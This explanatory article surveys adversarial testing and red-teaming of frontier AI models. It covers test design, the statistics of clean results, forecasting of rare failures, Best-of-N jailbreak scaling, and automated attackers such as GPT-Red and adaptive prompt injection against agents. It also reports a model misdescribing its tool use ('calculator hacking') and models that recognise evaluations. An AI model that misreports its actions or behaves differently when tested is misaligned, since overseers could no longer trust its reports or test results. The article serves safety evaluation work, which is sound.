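# Adversarial testing and red-teaming of frontier AI models, from training to deployment

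## What adversarial testing is and when it is done

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail, to learn how it fails and how easily. It is routine for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test their own models this way, and government institutes, contractors, academics and members of the public test them too.

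Much of this work is called red teaming, a structured effort by people or programs to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are protections against harmful use, including training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are there to prevent. Adversarial training comes afterwards, when developers train the model or a filter to resist the attacks that testers found. Finding jailbreaks does not by itself make a model safer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point in its 2025 summary of a workshop on AI testing, which says that red teaming attempts to measure security, yet people often hear "we will red-team this model" as an assurance that the model will be safe.

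### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union.

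Computer security took up the idea too. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams", as red teams were first called in the field, against Multics, an early operating system for shared computers. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, considers the method in Anderson's 1972 report the basis of all penetration testing since. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had its own red teams for classified systems. Penetration testing focuses on finding flaws of any kind, whereas the US standards institute NIST defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, according to WTOP (2026).

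Red teaming as practiced in computer security fits language models imperfectly, because somebody has to decide whether the text a model produces counts as a failure. In a security test, the hacker either reads the protected file or does not. Participants in CSET's workshop agreed that the field had no best practices, and some researchers dispute that red teaming needs an adversary.

In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had just founded, tried to establish a common definition of red-teaming. Its *What is Red Teaming?* defines the term as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure, and gives four examples. Microsoft had more than 20 specialists probe the raw GPT-4 model, and later had more than 50 probe Bing chat, the product built on it,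 with its protections in place. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another, Gopher, and a scoring model to pick out the harmful answers. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts assessing whether its model could help someone cause harm by biological means.

The definition is hard to use because it covers all four exercises. Anthropic wanted to test a model's knowledge, while Microsoft wanted to find out what Bing chat would still do wrong with its protections in place. OpenAI's 2024 definition, which VentureBeat quotes, is narrower: a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It leaves out capabilities, though people continued to call capability tests "red teaming" as well.

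### Three questions about the same model

A test can check what a model can do (capability), whether its protections hold under attack (safeguards), or how it behaves when nobody is attacking it (alignment). A school might, for instance, give its pupils a maths tutor that runs on a language model and instruct it to give hints but never the final answer.

To test capability, a tester removes the instruction and gives the model a few hundred problems. Suppose it solves nearly all of them. To test the safeguard, the tester restores the instruction and plays a pupil who keeps trying to get the answer. Suppose the tutor gives in to one such pupil in five. To test alignment, the tester looks at ordinary questions from ordinary pupils and checks whether the tutor is honest about its work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a form of dishonesty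 called "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool to do sums but presented the action as a search. This was most frequent in GPT-5.1. The same tutor could therefore be excellent at maths, easy to persuade to give answers, and slightly dishonest about its methods.

None of these answers can replace another. A model that refuses every question on a subject scores zero on a test of knowledge, whatever it knows. Capability testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, when it tested whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained model refused. Both results are reassuring, but the next model may have the ability, and a new jailbreak may undo the refusal.

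Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show how much the answers can differ. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was the most capable model on cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated until then. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect cyber use and pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Anthropic describes the two as similar in alignment, since they share the same model. Fable 5's cyber score therefore greatly understates the underlying model's capability, which would matter if somebody got past the classifiers.

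The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reports capabilities and safeguards separately. It measured GPT-5.5's hacking skill on simulated networks and evaluated OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert red teamers testing the safeguards found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The jailbreak drew prohibited content on every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied.

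Not everyone follows this division. According to CSET, people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance a model can produce. For tests of safeguards, CSET recommends running the model both with and without them, so that the difference shows what the safeguards contribute. The term "safety evaluation" is also broad. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses it for any test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which includes both attacks, such as a user asking for something dangerous, and innocent requests, such as a user asking for the right dose of a drug.

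### The parts of a test

Every test has seven parts, and its result means little unless the tester states all of them. The table shows each part for an attack on the maths tutor's rule against giving answers.

| Part | What the tester states | Example: the maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | The model version, its safeguards, and its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it works) | The tutor exactly as pupils get it |
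| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have | A pupil with an ordinary account who wants the answer |
| Goals | The failures that the attacker tries to cause | Final answers to 100 homework problems |
| Attacker | The people or programs that carry out the attack | Ten teachers playing pupils |
| Attack budget | The attempts, time, money or computing power allowed | Ten conversations per problem |
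| Judge | The person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded | A script that looks for the right answer in the reply |
| Rule for adding up | How single results become one figure | A problem counts as lost if any of its ten conversations gives the answer away |

The last of these can change the reported attack success rate by itself. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 conversations leak an answer. The success rate is 3% per conversation. Per problem, it is 30% if every leak concerns a different problem, but 3% if all the leaks concern the same three. The choice of judge matters as much, because a script that searches for the number 42 will miss a leak worded as "one more than 41".

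Critics of AI red teaming complain most about which system gets tested. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on the bare model and neglect the product, the data and the people around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own operations, likewise defines the aim as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems. Microsoft's experience with Bing chat supports this view. Its testers already had a list of risks from the raw GPT-4 model but found new ones when they tested the product.

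How widely a finding applies depends on the threat model. In its 2023 biosecurity exercise, Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement of its public products. Those conditions were suitable for testing what the model could contribute in expert hands, but they provide much less evidence of what an anonymous customer could have got out of the public product before the company noticed.

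### From training run to later updates

Testing begins before the model is finished. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in its training, and test them. Most testers at this stage are the developer's own staff, who have access to the model itself and to records of its training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the things such policies set out.

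One reason to start testing early is that some safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches "High" capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". A developer that first measured capability at the end of training would learn too late that the system had needed safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

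However, repeatedly testing checkpoints can make the results less informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes how Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 and used the results to guide training. If the company continues until most tests pass and then releases that checkpoint, the released model is bound to pass most of them, so passing is weak evidence that it is aligned. The stopping rule is nostalgebraist's inference, since Anthropic does not state one. But the concern applies to any test that also guides training, and the natural solution is to hold some tests back until the end.

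The widest range of testers examines the finished model before its release. Staff and outside red teams attack its safeguards, and customers with early access try it on their own work. Governments may test it too. For example, the AI safety institutes that the US and UK then had jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and included a separate evaluation of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Adversarial testing at this stage is also partly a legal matter, since the EU's AI Act requires it for the most capable models.

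How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Someone with only the protected product can test its protections, but needs a helpful-only version to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. Questions about training and monitoring require even more access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work in a secure environment on its premises to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

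Companies use many models internally before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage. During research, the aim is to contain the model; during internal deployment, to test alignment and watch behaviour closely; and during external deployment, to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. Internal use can expose problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The employees using it were not red-teaming; they were giving it work to do over longer stretches than the tests had covered. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited use.

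After public release, both testers and real attackers probe the model. Independent researchers usually have the same access as any customer, while the developer can see traffic, complaints and incidents across the whole service and compare what it predicted with what happened.

Earlier test results may no longer apply after an update, because a new filter, tool or round of training makes the system different from the one that was tested. The usual precaution is a regression test, which reruns old attacks to check that the fixes still work. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from previous testing periods. On its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of this improvement would carry over to new attacks depends on how many attacks in the set were already known when Astra was in training.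 That is a good reason to also run new rounds of automated red teaming, as OpenAI did.

### Validity, coverage and reproducibility

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. An honesty test, for example, is not valid if the model recognises it as a test and behaves more honestly than it does with customers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

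Coverage is the share of possible failures that a test can reach. A team that tests only in English, as Majumdar and colleagues say most testers do, has incomplete coverage because it would miss a jailbreak that works only in Welsh.

Reproducibility means that other people who follow the same description get the same result. OpenAI only partly achieved this when it replayed the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, because randomness and imperfect reconstruction meant the model would not always try the same thing again.

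Improving one of the three can make another worse. A fixed list of questions is easy to repeat, but it covers only what its writers thought of, and developers can train on it. Skilled people who improvise cover more, but the Frontier Model Forum observes that their results vary with their creativity.

### Finding flaws and counting them

Finding flaws and estimating how common they are require different samples. A red team rightly looks where it expects failures, so the share of its attempts that succeed depends on the team's skill as well as on the model. For example, DeepMind used a model to write about 500,000 questions for Gopher. A better question-writing model would have drawn offensive replies from Gopher more often, but neither model's rate would measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

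To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, a tester needs a sample that resembles ordinary use, most of which will be unremarkable. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts undesired behaviour in the results. Across several GPT-5 models, the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Ordinary traffic can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI concluded from a retrospective analysis that the method would have exposed calculator hacking before release.

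It cannot find what hardly ever happens. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Take a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it even once in a million independent samples is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%,

yet a service that handles a billion messages would produce it about a hundred times. A red team that aims straight at such a failure may find it in an afternoon, though it will not know whether it has found a one-in-a-thousand problem or a one-in-a-billion one.

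Developers therefore use both designs, and results from one can be used in the other. Microsoft's testers found failures in weekly sessions on Bing chat, and these failures became seeds for larger datasets used to measure how widespread each problem was. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as separate methods. For deliberate misuse, though, even an accurate failure rate from past traffic is a poor guide to future failures, because a jailbreak may appear in no conversation until someone discovers it, and that person can then use it every time.

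## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a red team sends a model 299 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. It may be safe, or the team may have missed its failures by chance. If failures occur independently at rate p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

A model that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. So 299 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the 95% level. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/n for n clean trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure still leave room for a rate of about 0.1%.

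*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to published sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful requests, so a perfect score bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests, the chance would be 73%.

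### From a bound to a change of belief

The bound does not give the probability that the model is safe. That depends also on what the tester believed beforehand, and on how often an acceptable model would have passed. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses: the model is unsafe and fails at rate p_u, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate p_s. The ratio between the chances of a clean run under the two is

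Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If p_u is 1% and p_s is 0.5%, it takes 458 clean prompts to cut the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. A clean run of 299 prompts isn't enough, because the acceptable model would often fail that test too. It would pass 22% of the time and the unsafe model 5% of the time, so passing cuts the odds only about 4.5-fold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 AdvBench prompts gives a Λ of 0.77, which would lower a 50% belief that the model is unsafe to 44%.

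Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts that brings Λ down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s).

A failure that is ten times rarer thus needs about ten times as many prompts, as Kaur's figures show.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Clean prompts to rule it out at 95% | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
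| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The relevant column depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, needs the last column.

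Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The 100,000-prompt budget is an assumption, and a large developer can exceed it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on OpenAI's deployment simulation. But a budget ten times larger lowers the 1.4-in-100,000 threshold only tenfold, and nobody knows the true rates of the most catastrophic failures.

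### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a failure, the ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₁ is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by 54%. A test with no failures would have lowered them by 23%. The difference between these effects grows as failures get rarer. At an unsafe rate of one in 100,000, a single failure almost doubles the odds, while a clean result barely changes them.

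For common failures the order reverses. With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%, and above that rate the clean result is stronger evidence. Kaur presents this as a point in favour of benchmarks, since at a rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. But at 1% a single failure is reassuring too, which makes the comparison less striking. The unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure fits the acceptable model better and cuts the odds that the model is unsafe roughly sevenfold. A single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

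All this concerns how often a model fails, which is a separate question from whether it can produce some dangerous output at all. Clean trials provide very little evidence on that second question, though a single reproducible failure is enough to answer it.

### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to skilled red teams, if one trial means one whole campaign. Suppose a team would break nine in ten unsafe models and one in ten acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much.

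If the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to break this model is no evidence about which kind it is, because the team would fail on 10% of each, a ratio of 0.1/0.1. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five of its failed campaigns are still weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the discriminating team. So an attack success rate alone does not show how reassuring a failed attack should be.

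Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, a developer has to have the team attack a model known to have the flaw, called a positive control. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often testers broke them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

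Counting trials correctly also matters. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires somebody else to start over without knowing what the expert learned.

### Where the assumptions fail

Benchmark prompts are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many variants of one template. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur calls this a rough guide, but clustering certainly makes it easier to get a clean result by luck.

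It can be hard to tell what counted as a trial. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the harmful rate per prompt but not per response, and the rate per response is what matters to users.

The failure rate also depends on which judge scores the responses. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two automated judges scored the same responses, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. The tester has to choose the judge in advance, and the resulting bound on the failure rate covers only what that judge would count as a failure.

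A clean result also covers only inputs like those in the test, so a model could pass every test prompt and still fail on real prompts that differ from them. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks can still be useful, because they are meant to resemble attacks, not ordinary chats. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how closely they do.

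Testing with real inputs helps, but it can still underestimate how often a released model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues used inputs from recent ChatGPT conversations to test GPT-5.4 and predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses. The released model produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

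Finally, if the model recognises tests and is more careful in them, every clean trial results from that recognition, and another 10,000 would add almost no evidence about how the model behaves outside tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who sends a request once and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model always refuses it or complies once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

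The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line. The forecaster fits a line to the points and extends it. To predict the worst of 100,000 queries from a sample of 1,000, the forecaster reads off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

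Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst single query were that close. These forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, not only the extremes, underestimated it more than twice as often.

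A factor of ten is a generous margin, but the average error for the worst query was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), and some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of the experiments also measured, as a shortcut, the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of harmful answers in general.

Overall risk can be high even when the risk on each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%. A forecast of the risk from the worst query alone would not show this.

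In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare harmful outputs by steering a copy of the model towards them, sampling from the copy, and correcting for the steering. An output that the copy produces a hundred times as often as the original counts for one hundredth. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

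Testing only one response per query can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when researchers checked only its most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query, it answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once, without any jailbreak. For one query to Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the worst of 25 harmless rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%.

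Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were good. This was a fairly easy test, though, because a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both groups. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of rare events using only the model's responses. They worked in stages, finding the prompts with the most extreme results, searching near those for worse ones, and repeating the process. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final event has a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate the chance of extremely long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts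 came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and using a different model to build it changed the probabilities. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use.

In this work, no one has checked a forecast at the scale of a large public service. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means forecasting over six. They also drew both samples from the same source and did not include an attacker who learns from experience.

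### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same request many times with small random changes, a method Hughes and colleagues named Best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024. They found that the success rate over a set of requests rose predictably with the number of attempts. Once the success rate was high, the share of requests that had not succeeded after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, k^(−b).

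The power law was puzzling because, for any single request with success probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it by differences between requests. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.1% chance. The overall success rate is 5% after one attempt, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Nearly all the easy requests succeed within the first 100 attempts, so almost all later gains come from the hard ones. A power law appears when there are enough requests at every level of difficulty, right down to success rates near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

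If the pattern is regular, a tester can run 100 attempts and predict the result of 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, did so with the formula

1 − ASR_N ≈ (1 − ASR_n) × (n/N)^α,

where ASR_n is the success rate after n attempts and α describes how many very hard requests there are. If 60% of requests fall within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, then about 80% should fall within 1,000. Their mean error at 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specialised attack model on the first attempt and better by the fifteenth.

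Researchers still disagree about how to fit the curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues showed in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that fitting a straight line to the early points on a logarithmic plot can mislead, because the pattern at small numbers of attempts may differ from the pattern at large numbers. They instead estimated directly how difficulty varies across requests, and used more of the sampling budget on the hardest requests, which determine the result when the number of attempts is large.

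Biroli goes further and argues that there is no fixed power law. In his experiments on small open models, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. A defender who assumes a constant exponent will therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken. In predictions from 100 attempts up to 10,000, Biroli's formula was typically off by a factor of 1.2 in the share still unbroken, while the method of Feng and colleagues was off by 1.7 on one model and about 2 on another. Some reports find that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli suggests this happens because any test set has one hardest request, and the curve must follow that request once it is the only one left. The change came later with a larger test set.

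### Average-case and worst-case claims

A bound on a failure rate is an average-case claim, since it describes inputs drawn from some distribution. A worst-case claim is that no input in a given set makes the model fail. The "worst query" that Jones and colleagues forecast lies in between, because it is the worst of n random draws and may be far milder than the worst query that exists. Best-of-N curves are similar, because the attacker gets many attempts but doesn't learn from them.

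For accidents, the average case is usually what matters. If an AI maths tutor misleads one pupil in 10,000 about its methods, the harm is that rate times the number of pupils. The average case can be the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds a rare failure can reuse it.

Testers can search for the worst case by optimising their attacks. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, and may miss real ones because it covered the wrong kind of input or got stuck. When an optimiser finds nothing, the developer learns something about what that optimiser can find within its budget, but has no proof that other attacks would fail too.

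A formal guarantee would be stronger than a clean test result, but it has to specify which inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. Eshra and colleagues cite recent work that gives probabilistic guarantees over specified distributions of prompts or conversations. These are average-case guarantees, and they no longer hold when users or attackers send inputs from a different distribution. No one can establish a worst-case guarantee by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) allows 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens.

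A mathematical proof that a model never fails requires an exact definition of failure. Some properties are easy to define and prove. For example, a program that cuts every reply at 1,000 tokens guarantees that no reply will be longer, whatever the input. Harm has no exact definition, so a proof could at best show that a particular automated judge would never classify a reply as harmful, and this assurance would be only as reliable as the judge.

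## Automated attackers and how much they cover

A Best-of-N attacker learns nothing from a refusal. Most automated red teaming instead runs a loop in which each attempt can improve on the last:

1. An attacker, usually a language model, writes an input meant to cause a particular failure.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. The attacker reads the score, and often the answer too, and writes its next input.

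The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Against the maths tutor, an attacker might ask for the answer and get only a hint. If the judge gives partial credit for a revealing hint, the attacker can keep asking for slightly more. The judge's mistakes matter even more than in a fixed test because they change which attacks come next. If the judge misses an answer worded as "one more than 41", the attacker gets no reward and drops that approach.

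*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this learning helps by comparing an attacker that used its queries in sequence with one that made the same number of independent tries. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, especially when both had many queries.

### The first automated red team

The idea goes back to a DeepMind test described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the attacking questions, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies flagged the failures. At first, the attacker was given only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, which it continued. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

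Perez and colleagues then used those failures to improve the attacker. They put successful questions into its prompt as examples, fine-tuned it on them, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. The strongest version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept generating one hypothetical question that had worked.

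A more restrained version of the attacker produced questions as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries. The human and automated questions still exposed different failures. 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the attacker's original list, so the list was better at exposing failures that an innocent question could trigger. Perez and colleagues recommend automated testing as a complement to manual testing, because the attacker inherits biases from its training data and the judge can miss whole types of harm.

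### What access the attacker needs

A fixed prompt set needs only a way to send messages, but it cannot adapt to what the target does. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows how much this can matter for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, the benchmark's standard fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, while the best adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1%. The difference was much smaller against Claude Haiku 5.5, where the fixed attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in six.

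A program with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful reply more likely, keep the best ones and repeat. Developers can run this search on their own models, and anyone can run it on open ones. It can find weaknesses that no person would think to test for, but it often needs many queries, and Wallace and colleagues note that the attacks transfer poorly to other models. Many of the attacks are also unintelligible strings, which reveal little about what ordinary users will encounter.

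An attacking model that has only public access to its target writes a readable attack, reads the target's reply and revises the attack. Two well-known methods of this kind, PAIR and TAP, pursue one harmful goal at a time, as the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. They can show that a particular goal is reachable, but not how widespread the weakness is. They can also stay close to the attack they start from. When Damianakis and Psounis had an attacker refine AgentDojo's standard attack, 99% of its successes still used a technique from the original.

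Training an attacker with reinforcement learning requires a target to practise on and enough computing power for many attempts, but the trained attacker can be very fast. One such attacker, Climbing the Hill, broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B on its first attempt. The testers estimated that training it would have taken at least 78 hours of processor time on their hardware. The main weakness of this approach, which Perez and colleagues discovered, is that the attacker may end up repeating one kind of attack and stop trying others.

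### Attackers that developers run themselves

Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to probe Gemini continuously, partly because manual searching is slow and the models change quickly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the system for Gemini 4 rewards new techniques rather than new wordings, but Google has not published its list of techniques or its coverage figures.

OpenAI has published more about GPT-Red, which it trained by self-play, with an attacker and several defenders training against one another. Each round starts with an ordinary agent task (such as handling email), a place where the attacker may insert text or an image, and a harmful goal. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on what the defender did. Programs and other models then check that the final attack stays within the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender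 earns its reward by both resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.

Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public prompt injection contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to submit an attack without trying it first. GPT-Red, which was allowed practice attempts, did much better. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

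The contest comparison provides little evidence about whether people or GPT-Red are better at finding new kinds of failure, because the scenarios were fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The rules also limit GPT-Red to changing one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it does not search for other ways into the system.

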